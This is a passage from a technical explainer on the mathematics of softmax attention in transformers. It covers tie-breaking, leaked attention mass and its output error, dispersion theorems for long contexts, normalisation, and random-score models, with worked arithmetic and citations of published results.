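| Rightmost, with a term that does not use n | γn²·(s_j − 1/j) |

In each case, the head's output differs from that of unique-hard attention by at most 4·exp(−γ) times the size of the largest value, however many keys are tied.

The proof shows that the new scores have the ziggurat shape from the previous section, falling by at least γ with each position away from the selected key. Under the rightmost rule, the added term differs by k/(2n) between two tied keys k positions apart, and multiplying by 2γn makes this difference exactly kγ. A key that started at least 1 below the top gains less than 1/2 from the added term, so it stays more than 1/2 behind, or more than γn after scaling. This gap is large enough because any two positions are fewer than n steps apart.

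For the scores 2, 7, 3, 7, 6, with γ = 3 and n = 5, the rule adds a position term to each score and multiplies the result by 30. The 7 in fourth place becomes 222, the 7 in second place 216 and the 6 195, so the fourth position gets 99.75% of the weight. Without the scaling, the two 7s would differ by only 0.2 and split their combined weight 55/45 (own arithmetic).

Yang and colleagues use γ = 3 in several constructions because 4·exp(−3) is less than 1/4, so a later layer can remove the error by rounding. One of these constructions looks up the previous token. At an odd position, one head scores every even position 1/2 and every odd position −1/2, so all earlier even positions tie. The added term selects the rightmost of them, which is the position just before the current one. A second head handles even positions by scoring odd positions 1/2 and even positions −1/2.

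The term added to break ties must have a total range below 1, so that it cannot lift a key scoring 1 below the maximum above the top-scoring key. Fitting n positions into that range leaves some neighbours no more than about 1/n apart, whatever shape the term has. If two such neighbours tie, β must grow in proportion to n to separate them.

Concentrating attention on one of many tied keys by adding a small position-based term takes a much larger β than an ordinary gap does. Suppose n = 1,000 keys tie, and the head adds j/(2n) to the score of the key at position j. At β = 10 the rightmost key gets 0.5% of the weight, and reaching 95% takes β ≈ 6,000. If instead one key scores 1 above the other 999, it reaches 95% at β ≈ 9.9. With a million keys, the required β is about 6 million for the tie and 16.8 for the single top key (own arithmetic).

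The term −1/j needs even larger scaling, growing as n², because its values at neighbouring positions j and j+1 differ by only 1/(j(j+1)). This difference is 1/2 at the start of the text but only about a millionth near position 1,000. However, a model generating text from left to right can use this term without knowing how long the text will become, with the current position replacing n in the scaling.

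Yang and colleagues expect any construction of this kind to need a factor that grows at least as fast as n, because a theorem limits how much one token can change the output of a fixed transformer. Their rule still scales the queries by a factor of log n less than an earlier construction for recalling the last value written to a memory, which scaled them by n·log n.

### How often exact ties occur

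Hayase and Karakida counted exact ties for the highest score in two models. They ran Qwen-7B-Chat, an open language model from Alibaba, on books and scientific papers in windows longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens. They also trained a GPT model with 124 million parameters from scratch on web text, with a context of 1,024 tokens. For each sampled head and query position, they recorded the scores of all keys before softmax.

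| Model | Text | Setting | Score lists with a tie at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | Books | 16,384-token window | 7.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | Books | 32,768-token window | 8.8% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | Scientific papers | 16,384-token window | 6.8% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | Scientific papers | 32,768-token window | 7.2% |
| GPT, 124 million parameters | SlimPajama | 25,000 training steps | 2.8% |
| GPT, 124 million parameters | SlimPajama | 100,000 training steps | 6.0% |
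| GPT, 124 million parameters | OpenWebText | 25,000 training steps | 4.0% |
| GPT, 124 million parameters | OpenWebText | 100,000 training steps | 5.7% |

Ties became more common between the two training checkpoints on both collections of web text, though each result comes from a single training run.

Hayase and Karakida's test for a tie was slightly looser than strict equality. For each list of scores, they count the keys within a distance t of the top score, including the top key, divide the logarithm of that count by t, and take the largest result over all t. An exact tie makes the result infinite, and they treat any list with a result above 100,000 as tied. For two keys at the top, this cut-off corresponds to a gap of about 0.000007 (own arithmetic), far too small to noticeably affect how attention is split between them. They also state a numerical tolerance of 10⁻⁶, which, according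 to their appendix, they use when finding the t that gives the largest result.

These percentages do not identify which keys tied, so they do not measure how often repeated words share the top score. The appendix describes the tied lists as "sink-token" rows, a term for heads that direct much of their attention to a token, often the first, regardless of its content. Low-precision rounding can also create ties.

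Hayase and Karakida left the tied lists out of the rest of their analysis, but the remaining lists still had near-ties. In the list they chose to represent Qwen-7B-Chat on books at 32,768 tokens, about four keys, including the top-scoring key, are within 0.33 of the top score. With three other keys that close and the scores used as measured, the top-scoring key gets at most 32% of the attention, whatever the remaining keys' scores are (own arithmetic).

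## From leaked mass to error in the head's output

The leaked mass λ is the share of attention weight that goes to lower-scoring tokens. Its effect on the head's output depends on those tokens' value vectors.

Write v* for the winner's value and v̄ for the average value of the competitors, with each competitor counted in proportion to its weight. The winner has a weight of 1−λ and the competitors together have λ, so

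output = (1−λ)·v* + λ·v̄

Hard attention would output v*. Subtracting it gives the error:

output − v* = λ·(v̄ − v*)

This is exact for numbers and for vectors. If several tokens tie for the top score, v* is the average of their values, which is what average-hard attention outputs.

In the five-token list 2, 5, 3, 7, 6, the leak is 0.346 and the competitors' weighted average is 5.59. The error is 0.346 × (5.59 − 7) = −0.49, which lowers the output from 7 to 6.51, as before (own arithmetic).

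### The largest possible error

Let D be the distance from the winner's value to the farthest competitor's value. Any average of the competitors' values is at most D from the winner's value, so the size of the error is at most λD. It equals λD when all competitors have the same value.

In the five-token list, D is 5, the distance from 7 to 2, so the limit on the error is 1.73. The actual error is much smaller because the 2 gets only 0.4% of the weight. In this head a token's value is also its score, so the values that would add the most error get the least attention. If all four competitors kept their scores but had the value 2, the output would be 5.27 (own arithmetic).

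Published bounds usually multiply 2λ, the total difference between the soft and hard weights, by v_max, the size of the largest value. This gives the bound of 4·exp(−γ)·v_max that Yang and colleagues prove for ziggurat scores in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*. For scores with only a minimum gap of γ, it gives 2n·exp(−γ)·v_max, with or without ties.

The limit λD is never looser than 2λ·v_max, because two values of size at most v_max are at most 2·v_max apart. It can be much tighter when the values are large but close together. If every value lies between 1,000 and 1,001, a 1% leak changes the output by at most 0.01, while the limit 2λ·v_max is about 20 (own arithmetic).

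### Competitors that cancel and competitors that agree

Two heads that leak the same share of attention can have very different outputs. In one example, the winning token has the value vector (1, 0), and 1,000 competitors that each score 6.5 below the winner together receive 60% of the attention.

Suppose half the competitors carry (0, 1) and the other half (0, −1). Their values cancel, and the head outputs (0.40, 0), which points in the same direction as the hard-attention output but is only 40% as long. If all the competitors carry (0, 1) instead, the head outputs (0.40, 0.60). A later step that picks the larger entry gets the right answer in the first case and the wrong one in the second (own arithmetic).

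Something like the first case happens when a head averages over many unrelated tokens. In *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) consider tokens drawn independently from a finite vocabulary, with values that average to zero over that vocabulary. They prove that each entry of the head's output varies less and less between sequences as they get longer. The output approaches a constant, which is zero if the scores are unrelated to the values.

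The same trend appeared in experiments on the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, even though tokens in text are not independent. For random tokens with position information removed, the standard deviation of one output entry fell roughly as one over the square root of the sequence length. It also fell clearly for ordinary sentences.

### When a copying head gives the wrong answer

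A copying head raises the output logit of whatever token it attends to, where an output logit is the network's final score for a possible next token. Suppose every token's value raises its own logit by the same amount, κ, relative to all the others, and nothing else affects the output. The winner then has a higher output logit than another token if its attention weight exceeds the total weight on all copies of that token.

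If the rival appears c times, each time at a gap of Δ, its copies together have c·exp(−Δ) times the winner's weight. The winner's logit exceeds the rival's by

κ·(1 − c·exp(−Δ)) / (1 + S)

where S is again the odds of the leak. The denominator is always positive, so the head prefers the winner exactly when c·exp(−Δ) is below 1, or equivalently when Δ is greater than log c. Other tokens in the context increase S and shrink the difference, but they cannot reverse it.

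At a gap of 3 the turning point is exp(3), or about 20.1 copies (own arithmetic).

| Competitors, all at gap 3 | Leaked mass | Weight on the winner | Weight on the strongest rival token | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 copies of one token | 33.2% | 66.8% | 33.2% | Right |
| 20 copies of one token | 49.9% | 50.1% | 49.9% | Right |
| 21 copies of one token | 51.1% | 48.9% | 51.1% | Wrong |
| 30 copies of one token | 59.9% | 40.1% | 59.9% | Wrong |
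| 10 copies each of three tokens | 59.9% | 40.1% | 20.0% | Right |
| 30 different tokens | 59.9% | 40.1% | 2.0% | Right |

The last three rows have the same leak, but it produces a wrong answer only when it all goes to one lower-scoring token. A leak below one half never causes a wrong answer in such a head, because no lower-scoring token can then have more weight than the top-scoring one. A larger leak causes a wrong answer only if enough of it goes to a single token.

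The max-finding head with a separate output slot for each number works this way. Adding two more 6s to the five-token list puts 0.44 in the slot for 7 and 0.49 in the slot for 6, so the head outputs 6 as the maximum (own arithmetic).

When the leaked weight is spread over different tokens, the correct answer still has the highest logit, but its readout margin, which is how far that logit stands above the best wrong one, shrinks. With 1,000 different tokens at a gap of 3, the top-scoring token has 2.0% of the weight and each of the others has 0.1%, so the margin is only 1.9% of κ. With a million different tokens, it is about 0.002% of κ (own arithmetic).

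A trained head may copy some tokens more strongly than others. If the winner's value raises its own logit by a and the rival's value raises its own by b, the condition becomes c·b·exp(−Δ) < a. A strongly copied token can therefore win with less attention than its rival. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) reports this in transformers trained to remember a single bit. Some models put more weight on a wrong token than on the right one and still answered correctly. When the researchers multiplied each value vector by its attention weight, the right token's vector was the longest.

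### Looking up a position number

Sometimes a head has to output a position's index, so the value at position j is j. The largest value is then n, and a bound that multiplies the leaked mass by v_max grows with the context length. The output can still be accurate at any length if the scores fall fast enough on either side of the target.

Yang and colleagues prove this for scores of γ(2tj − j²), where t is the target, a whole number from 1 to n, and γ is at least 1. A position k steps from the target scores γk² less than the target. The output differs from t by at most

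(3/2)·exp(−γ)

with no dependence on n.

The proof adds up the competitors' contributions to the error. A position k steps away has a weight of at most exp(−γk²) and a value that is wrong by k, so it contributes at most k·exp(−γk²). Positions to the right of the target raise the output and positions to the left lower it, so the total error is at most the larger side's contribution. The nearest position on that side contributes at most exp(−γ). An integral bounds the sum of the rest by exp(−γ)/(2γ), which is at most half of exp(−γ) when γ is at least 1.

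At γ = 1 the bound is 0.55. If the target is in the middle of a long sequence, the head leaks 43.6% of its attention, but the leaks on the two sides cancel and the error is zero. If the target is the first position, the head leaks 27.9%, all to one side, and the error is 0.29. Both outputs round to the right position. A head that looks up the first of 1,001 positions, when every other position scores 11.5 lower, leaks only 1%. But that 1% goes to positions 500 steps away on average, so the output is off by 5 (own arithmetic).

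The gap doesn't have to grow as fast as the squared distance. If it grew in proportion to k, the contributions k·exp(−γk) would still have a finite sum. A gap of γ + 2·log k would be too small for a target at one end, because the contributions would shrink only as 1/k and their sum would grow with log n, even though the leak would stay bounded (own arithmetic).

Yang and colleagues need this lookup for counting. Uniform attention computes an average, so it can give the fraction of the first i tokens that have some property, but not their number. A second head turns the fraction into a count. For a count of c, its scores are 3(2cj − j²)/i, which peak at position c, and it outputs the position number. Because the scores are divided by i, the gap between the highest score and the next is only 3/i, so the head also needs an inverse temperature of n. Its output is then within 1/4 of the count.

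Some of the formulas the construction implements multiply several counts by whole numbers and add the results, which magnifies the errors in the counts. If the absolute values of the multipliers add up to M, the construction scales the scores up by a further factor of M. This brings each count within 1/(4M) of its true value, so the combined result is within 1/4 of its true value.

### Errors in later layers

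A later head computes its queries, keys and values from vectors that already contain errors. Averaging does not amplify errors in the values, because a weighted average of errors is no larger than the largest of them. Errors in the scores matter more because they change the weights.

If every score is off by up to ε, a gap of Δ can shrink to Δ − 2ε, which multiplies a competitor's contribution to S by exp(2ε). For example, 1,000 competitors at a gap of 11.5 together leak 1%. Score errors of 0.5 can raise that leak to 2.7%, and errors of 2 can raise it to 36% (own arithmetic). Once ε exceeds Δ/2, a competitor can score higher than the winner.

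Yang and colleagues follow these errors through a whole network. They take a transformer with average-hard attention, replace it with softmax at inverse temperature β, and keep all other parameters the same. If the vectors entering a layer are off by a small enough ε, and β is at least 1, the vectors leaving it are off by at most

K·x·(n·exp(−βΔ) + β·x·ε)

Here Δ is the smallest gap in the hard-attention network for inputs of length n, x is the larger of 1 and the largest entry in the initial token vectors, and K is a constant that depends on the network. The first term is the error that this layer's leak adds. The second is the error from earlier layers, which this layer can magnify by a factor proportional to β.

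As with inexact ties in a single head, raising β shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The final error still falls once β is large enough, because the leak shrinks exponentially with β while the magnification over a fixed number of layers grows only as a power of β. A β of order (1/Δ)·log(n·x/Δ) is enough to keep the final error below any tolerance that shrinks no faster than a power of 1/n. The constant factor in this β grows with the number of layers, exponentially according to the paper.

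A positive gap always exists for a given length because there are only finitely many inputs of that length, but it may be tiny. Published hard-attention constructions often have gaps of order 1/n, 1/n² or 1/n³, and a gap of 1/n³ requires a β of order n³·log n.

### Margins that shrink with length

A network can also fail because its correct outputs are too close to its wrong ones. Yang and colleagues give the example of a transformer that David Chiang and Peter Cholak designed to decide whether a string has an odd number of 1s. Its outputs for "yes" and "no" get closer together as the string grows. This must happen in any transformer for this task that meets the conditions of the theorem limiting how much one token can change the output, because changing one symbol changes the answer.

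A small margin between outputs is enough if the only remaining step is to pick the larger one, but not if the next module requires inputs that differ by a fixed amount. For example, outputs that are 1/n apart are too close for a module that needs one input below 1/4 and the other above 3/4.

In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025) work out the decline for a task in which the network must give equal probability to every token that is absent from its input. They study one-layer transformers with constant attention, where all scores are equal. No weight leaks to lower-scoring tokens, but each token's weight is only 1/s at length s.

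They define a network's precision as the amount by which the output logit of every absent token exceeds that of every present token. Suppose a network has precision C on inputs of one and two tokens, and on one-token inputs every absent token's logit exceeds the present token's by less than 2C. Then the theorem guarantees a precision of 2C/s on every longer input.

The ranking stays correct at every length, but the probabilities become inaccurate. If C is 10, the guaranteed margin at 100 tokens is 0.2. At that margin, an absent token would be only 1.22 times as likely as a present one, compared with about 22,000 times at a margin of 10 (own arithmetic).

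### Rounding

If the correct values are 0 and 1, the feed-forward layer after the head can remove small errors completely. This layer processes each position separately, using units called ReLUs that replace negative numbers with zero. Yang and colleagues use the function

2·ReLU(x − 1/4) − 2·ReLU(x − 3/4)

which turns every input up to 1/4 into exactly 0 and every input from 3/4 upwards into exactly 1. The next layer then starts without any inherited error. Two inputs of 0.500 and 0.501, however, become 0.500 and 0.502, so the function does little for a margin of 1/1,000.

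If the values are 0 and 1, D is at most 1 and the error is at most λ, so a leak of up to 25% is harmless. The lookup head in the *Cookbook* therefore needs a gap of only log(3(N−1)), or 8.01 for N = 1,000, instead of log(8N) (own arithmetic).

Rounding to many possible values takes a larger network. The graph of the rounding function is a staircase with at least 2^p straight pieces for p-bit outputs, and a ReLU network with ℓ layers of m units can produce at most (2m)^ℓ pieces. To distinguish about a million positions, or 20 bits, a two-layer network therefore needs at least 512 units per layer (own arithmetic). When a network's intermediate values do not come from a finite set, there is nothing to round to, so Yang and colleagues have to track errors through every layer in the general case.

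### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. The original version subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square. Both can undo a loss of size but cannot separate the highest-scoring token's contribution from those of the lower-scoring tokens.

Hard attention would give (1, 0) in both of the earlier examples, where softmax attention gave (0.40, 0) and (0.40, 0.60). RMSNorm turns (0.40, 0) and (1, 0) into the same vector, so it removes the error completely when the competing tokens' values cancel. When those values agree, the second entry is still 1.5 times the first after rescaling, although it should be 0.

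Liu and colleagues describe when normalisation makes dilution harmless in their task. The input is a series of write, read and ignore instructions, each followed by a bit, and at every read the network must output the most recently written bit. If the head's value matrix maps ignore instructions and their bits to zero, these tokens still take attention but only shrink the output, and normalisation restores its size. The direction of the output depends only on the writes. Dilution then does not affect the final prediction, however long the sequence, as long as the number of writes stays below a fixed limit.

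The limit matters because older writes still take attention weight from the newest one. If the newest write scores 3 above five older writes of the opposite bit, it gets about four times their combined attention weight, however many tokens the head ignores. Thirty such older writes would together outweigh it (own arithmetic). Liu and colleagues name this dilution as a possible cause of their models' errors on sequences with more writes than in training.

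Zsámboki and colleagues propose applying RMSNorm to the attention output to remove the factor of 1/s in their task. In a simplified version of the task, where each input token lowers only its own entry of the output, the normalisation removes only part of the decline. At length s the output has s entries of size 1/s, so its root mean square falls as 1/√s. After normalisation the entries still shrink as 1/√s, because the vector's fixed size is spread over more entries. Going from 2 tokens to 100 reduces the margin by a factor of 7 instead of 50 (own arithmetic).

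Where the normalisation is applied also matters. A transformer normally adds the head's output to the vector already stored at that position, and most current models normalise this sum just before the next layer uses it. If the stored vector is large, a shrunken attention output remains a small part of the sum after normalisation. In the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues avoid this by clipping every entry to either δ or −δ before normalisation, where δ is the size of the weak signal. Normalisation then turns each entry into 1 or −1.

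Their recipe also requires setting to zero the small constant that implementations add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 10⁻⁵, normalisation turns a signal of 1/100 into 0.95, but 1/1,000 into 0.30 and 1/10,000 into 0.03 (own arithmetic). So in practice, normalisation can restore a margin of order 1/n only up to a certain length.

Normalisation produces a modest gain in trained heads. Li and colleagues trained one-layer, single-head transformers on up to 16 items, with and without layer normalisation directly after the attention output, and averaged the results over 100 training runs. With 4,096 items, normalisation raised accuracy from 44.2% to 49.2% on the max-finding task and from 38.7% to 44.1% on a dictionary-lookup task. It also made the overall size of the output vectors more stable, but individual entries still varied less as the input grew.

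## Theorems on a fixed head and a growing context

Several theorems show what must happen to a trained head, whose learned matrices are fixed, once the text is long enough.

### The dispersion lemma

Veličković and colleagues start from a limit on the scores. Suppose every score lies between m and M, and let δ = M − m be the width of that range. At an inverse temperature of 1, every weight then satisfies

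exp(−δ)/n ≤ weight ≤ exp(δ)/n

For the upper bound, a key's exponential is at most exp(M), and each of the n exponentials in the denominator is at least exp(m). The weight is therefore at most exp(M)/(n·exp(m)), which equals exp(δ)/n. Exchanging m and M gives the lower bound. At any other inverse temperature β, βδ replaces δ.

If δ stays fixed while n grows, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Once n exceeds exp(δ)/ε, every weight is below ε.

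The upper bound is slightly loose because its proof replaces the key's own exponential with exp(M) in the numerator but with exp(m) in the denominator. The largest possible weight for scores in a range of width δ is exp(δ)/(exp(δ) + n − 1), reached when one key scores M and all the others score m. This is the earlier formula for competitors at one gap, with Δ = δ. The next table gives the lengths, calculated from this formula, beyond which no key can have more than half or more than 1% of the attention (own arithmetic).

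| Width of the score range, δ | No weight above 50% beyond | No weight above 1% beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 150 keys | about 14,700 keys |
| 10 | about 22,000 keys | about 2.2 million keys |
| 20 | about 485 million keys | about 48 billion keys |
| 30 | about 10.7 trillion keys | about 1,060 trillion keys |

Each extra unit of width multiplies these lengths by e. The 1% limit is about 29,000 keys at the average width in Gemma 2B (5.69) and about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ keys at the largest width in Gemma 7B (32.74).

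### Why a transformer's scores stay in a fixed range

The lemma requires a range that does not widen with n. Veličković and colleagues prove that such a range exists for any transformer with a finite vocabulary, continuous feed-forward layers and softmax attention.

The proof bounds the vectors at each layer in turn. A finite vocabulary gives finitely many input vectors, so they lie in a closed and bounded region. A continuous feed-forward layer maps this region to another closed and bounded region. An attention head outputs a weighted average of its values, which stays within the region the values span, however many tokens it includes. Repeating this argument for every layer confines the queries and keys to regions whose size does not depend on n, so their dot products have a fixed range. The argument still works if the network adds position vectors to its inputs, as long as the size of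 those vectors has a fixed bound across all positions.

Depth can speed up dispersion. In a network without causal masking, every token attends to the whole text. If the network also lacks residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, and all heads in one layer disperse completely, every token ends up with the same vector. All scores in later layers then tie, so later heads can only average. Residual connections and causal masking keep the vectors different, so later layers can widen the range of scores again, though not beyond the fixed limit.

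### Sharp heads need large matrices

Liu and colleagues state the limit in terms of the head's learned matrices. Their proposition on "leaky soft attention" assumes that no token vector is longer than 1. Let σ be the largest singular value of the combined query-key matrix, which is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. Every score then lies between −σ and σ, and no weight can exceed

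exp(σ) / (exp(σ) + (n−1)·exp(−σ)) = 1 − (n−1) / (n−1 + exp(2σ))

This is again the formula for competitors at one gap, with a gap of 2σ.

For a head to be sharp, σ must therefore be at least half the gap in the earlier table. Putting 99% of the attention on one key requires a σ of at least 5.75 when there are 1,000 other keys and at least 9.21 when there are a million (own arithmetic).

Veličković and colleagues show that the width of the range is at most twice the product of four numbers: the largest singular value of the query matrix, that of the key matrix, the length of the vector that produces the query, and the length of the longest token vector. Layer normalisation just before the head fixes the two lengths, so only larger singular values can raise the bound.

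Matrices large enough for any particular length exist, but training may not produce them. Veličković and colleagues suggest this is because noisy labels discourage very large parameters and a head that is already sharp has small gradients.

### Why one symbol has little effect

Michael Hahn had proved a related limit on the output of a whole network in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019). Changing any one input symbol except the last alters the network's vector at the final position by at most C/n, where the constant C depends on the learned matrices.

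Dispersion explains this. In the first layer, the changed token has a weight of order 1/n at every other position, so the outputs there change by order 1/n. In the second layer, the final position averages over one token that may have changed a lot but has little weight, and many tokens that have each changed very little, so its output also changes by order 1/n. With any fixed number of layers, the change is still of order 1/n, but with a larger constant.

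The limit affects PARITY, the task from the previous section of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s. When two long strings differ in a single bit, the network cannot assign high probability to the correct answer for both.

Hahn's result therefore limits cross-entropy, which penalises low confidence, but not accuracy, because a probability of 50.1% for the right answer still counts as correct. For unique-hard attention, Hahn proved that no transformer can recognise PARITY at all. He explained that an equally strong result for softmax would settle a major open problem in computational complexity.

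### Low confidence or wrong answers

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built transformers that are correct at every length even though their confidence vanishes. Their simplest example decides whether a string starts with a 1. One head gives the first symbol a score of c and every other key a score of 0. The first symbol's value is 1/2 if it is a 1 and −1/2 if it is a 0, and all other values are 0. The output is therefore

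±(1/2)·exp(c) / (exp(c) + n − 1)

The output always has the right sign, but its size shrinks as n grows. With c = 5, the network gives the right answer a probability of 51.6% at n = 1,000 and 50.02% at n = 100,000 (own arithmetic). The PARITY network's output is smaller still. For even n, its size is 2·tanh(c)/n² and its sign depends on the answer. Neither network made an error in tests on strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

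However, Veličković and colleagues prove that dispersion must eventually cause wrong answers when the task is to find a maximum. In a list with one token a and n−1 copies of a smaller token b, the weight on a shrinks as n grows, so the head's output approaches its output for a list that contains only b. If the rest of the network is continuous and clearly answers b for the all-b list, it must also answer b for the mixed list once n is large enough, which is wrong. If it does not answer b for the all-b list, it is already wrong there.

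The two results are compatible because the outputs approach different limits. In Chiang and Cholak's network, the limit is zero, which is the boundary between yes and no, so even a tiny remainder determines the answer. The max-finding proof excludes this case by assuming that the network's top two answers never tie.

Veličković and colleagues guarantee the error only once the weight on a falls below the rounding precision of the number format, but the error can happen much sooner. At a gap of 10, the copying head from the previous section fails at about 22,000 copies of b, while the weight on a falls below the precision of the 32-bit format only at about 185 billion copies (own arithmetic).

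### Multiplying scores by log n

Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers to check the first symbol, and found that the models could perform poorly on strings longer than those in training. To address this, they multiplied all attention scores by log n. They report that this helped on the task and improved machine translation on sentences longer than those in training.

In their hand-built head, the multiplication changes the gap from c to c·log n. Since exp(c·log n) equals n^c, the first symbol's weight becomes

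n^c / (n^c + n − 1)

This weight approaches 1 for c above 1 and one half for c = 1. For c below 1 it still falls to zero, but more slowly than before. At n = 1,000, the weight is 99.9% for c = 2, 50% for c = 1 and 3.1% for c = 0.5. Without the multiplication, the weight for c = 2 is only 0.7% (own arithmetic).

The dispersion lemma allows this because the inverse temperature is no longer fixed. Substituting β = log n turns the lemma's upper bound into n^(δ−1), which doesn't restrict the weights if δ is at least 1. A faster or slower rate than log n may suit other patterns of scores, although Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) also find a critical scaling of order log n in a simplified model of attention.

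### Groups of keys and finite lengths

The theorems limit the weight on each key, but not the total weight on a group of keys. As in the earlier lists drawn from a finite range, copies of the top-scoring token can together keep a steady share of the weight. If r tokens tie for the top score, their combined share is at least r/n, because each gets at least the average weight of 1/n. The leaked weight therefore has to approach 100% only if the tied tokens' fraction of the context approaches zero.

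The theorems also place little limit on attention at moderate lengths when the range of scores is wide. With δ = 20, a head could put 98% of its attention on one key at the top of the range if ten million others all scored at the bottom (own arithmetic). The theorems do not predict how a head's scores will be arranged within the range.

### Ways out, by assumption

Yang and colleagues sort the known ways around Hahn's result by the assumption each one drops. The first four rows of the table follow their list, and the last row covers alternatives to ordinary softmax attention that Veličković and colleagues propose.

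| Assumption dropped | Method | Effect on dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature | Multiply the scores by a factor that grows with n | One key can keep a large weight |
| Bounded position vectors | Use position vectors that grow with n | One key can keep a large weight |
| Network of fixed size | Round the outputs with a feed-forward network that grows with n | Weights still shrink, but rounding can correct the output |
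| Limited sensitivity of each layer | Use layer normalisation without the usual added constant | Weights still shrink, but normalisation enlarges the output |
| Softmax over the whole context | Use hard attention, fixed-size windows or weights that need not sum to one | The lemma no longer applies |

The third and fourth methods avoid Hahn's result but not the dispersion lemma, which requires only bounded scores. Layer normalisation, for example, produces vectors of fixed norm, so the next head's scores stay bounded.

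Layer normalisation can restore the network's confidence at any length. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that reduces the final vector to s, −s and zeros, where s is the network's output, which shrinks as the input gets longer. Normalisation rescales s to the same size however small it was, and the output layer can then multiply it by any factor. This works only without the constant that implementations add to the variance. With that constant, the loss in their tests was lower than without normalisation but still grew with length.

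Veličković and colleagues suggest discontinuous feed-forward layers as another way to avoid dispersion. But jumps of limited size would leave the scores bounded, so the weights would still disperse. They could only help the network respond to small differences afterwards.

They also propose an adaptive temperature, which sharpens a head when its attention is too spread out, but they acknowledge that their theory still applies to it. Attention weights that need not sum to one avoid dispersion but make it harder to rank tokens.

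Replacing the exponential with another fixed function does not stop the weights from shrinking as the context grows. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any smooth, positive function that does not depend on the context length n. On a bounded range of scores, such a function has a smallest and a largest value, both positive. Every weight is at most the ratio of the largest to the smallest, divided by n, so the upper limit again shrinks as 1/n.

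### How many tokens one head can keep apart

Mudarisov and colleagues also claim that one head can distinguish at most about 80% of its selected tokens from the rest. The selected tokens are the N with the highest weights, and s is the sum of their vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A selected token counts as distinguishable if its weighted vector lies within a distance r of s. In their experiments, r is the distance from s to the nearest weighted vector of an unselected token.

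Their theorem assumes that all token vectors have the same length M, point in uniformly random directions and lie at least some minimum distance apart. It gives an upper limit on the expected share of distinguishable tokens, which is the average over the selected tokens of

exp(−(r − ξ_i)² / (16M²))

Here ξ_i is an estimate, on the high side, of the distance between token i's weighted vector and s.

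The 80% figure does not follow from this formula. Because the attention weights add up to one, r and ξ_i both lie between 0 and M, so they differ by at most M. The formula therefore never gives a limit below exp(−1/16), or about 94% (own arithmetic).

The limit fails when N = 1. Then s is the selected token's own weighted vector, so the token is certainly distinguishable and the true share is 100%. But ξ is zero, and the formula gives exp(−r²/(16M²)), which is less than 100%. The error comes from an inequality about how often a random quantity falls well below its average, which the proof applies even when r is above the average.

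A simple example also rules out a general cap of 80%. Suppose the N selected tokens have perpendicular vectors and share almost all the attention equally. Each selected token's weighted vector is then about M·√(N−1)/N from s, and each unselected token's is slightly farther, at about M/√N, so all N selected tokens are distinguishable (own arithmetic).

The 80% figure comes from an experiment in which Mudarisov and colleagues ran the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on chapters of *War and Peace*. The distinguishable share fell until N reached about 16 and then stayed between 70% and 85%. The measurement uses the tokens' embedding vectors, not the value vectors that the head averages.

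A second claim in the paper is that the total distance from s to the weighted vectors of all unselected tokens must go to zero when the number of selected tokens grows in proportion to the context. The proof covers only the case where the selection expands to the entire context, leaving no unselected tokens to add up. With half the tokens selected, equal weights and vectors pointing in random directions, the total instead grows roughly in proportion to √n (own arithmetic).

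## Random competitors and how fast scores must sharpen with length

The theorems on growing contexts hold for any arrangement of scores within a range, so they describe the worst case. To describe a typical case, researchers treat the scores of the n competitors as random, most often as independent draws from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Here σ does not mean the size of a matrix. Since β multiplies every score, doubling β doubles σ.

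### The random energy model

Physicists call this set-up the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced as a simple model of disordered magnets. In this model, a huge number of states have independent random energies, and each state's probability is proportional to an exponential of its energy. Attention weights have the same form, with keys in place of states. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, use this match to study transformers before training, when the learned matrices are still random and the scores really are Gaussian.

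The average of exp(s) over the Gaussian distribution is exp(σ²/2), so the exponentials of n competitors add up to n·exp(σ²/2) on average. Whether a typical list comes close to that average depends on which scores contribute most to it. Ignoring slowly varying factors, about n·exp(−x²/(2σ²)) competitors score near x, and each contributes exp(x). Their product is largest at x = σ², where there are about n·exp(−σ²/2) competitors.

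That number is above 1 when σ is below √(2 log n). A typical list then contains such keys, and its total is close to n·exp(σ²/2). When σ is above √(2 log n), the average comes from scores too high to appear in a typical list. The total of a typical list then comes from its highest scores, which are near σ√(2 log n), so the logarithm of the total is about σ√(2 log n). *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) derives the same boundary using this grouping of keys by score. For n = 100,000, the boundary is at σ = 4.80 (own arithmetic).

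The effective number of keys sharing the weight is the reciprocal of the sum of the squared weights. It equals K when K keys share the weight equally. For σ below half the boundary, it is about n·exp(−σ²). With 100,000 competitors, that is about 36,800 keys at σ = 1 and 10,500 at σ = 1.5 (own arithmetic).

Above the boundary, a few top keys hold most of the weight, which physicists call freezing. Giorlandino and Goldt find that the expected sum of squared weights is 1 − √(2 log n)/σ in the limit of long sequences. When σ is twice the boundary value, this sum is 1/2, the same as if two keys shared all the weight equally. The change is less abrupt at practical lengths. The softmax total already has non-Gaussian fluctuations at half the boundary, and simulations with 1,024 tokens matched the theory only qualitatively.

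### The lead a planted winner needs

Now add one key with a chosen score w, called a planted winner. In the diffuse regime, where σ is below √(2 log n), it holds half the attention when exp(w) equals the competitors' total:

w = log n + σ²/2

The best rival scores about σ√(2 log n). Subtracting this from w gives the lead the winner needs over its best rival:

log n − σ√(2 log n) + σ²/2 = (√(log n) − σ/√2)²

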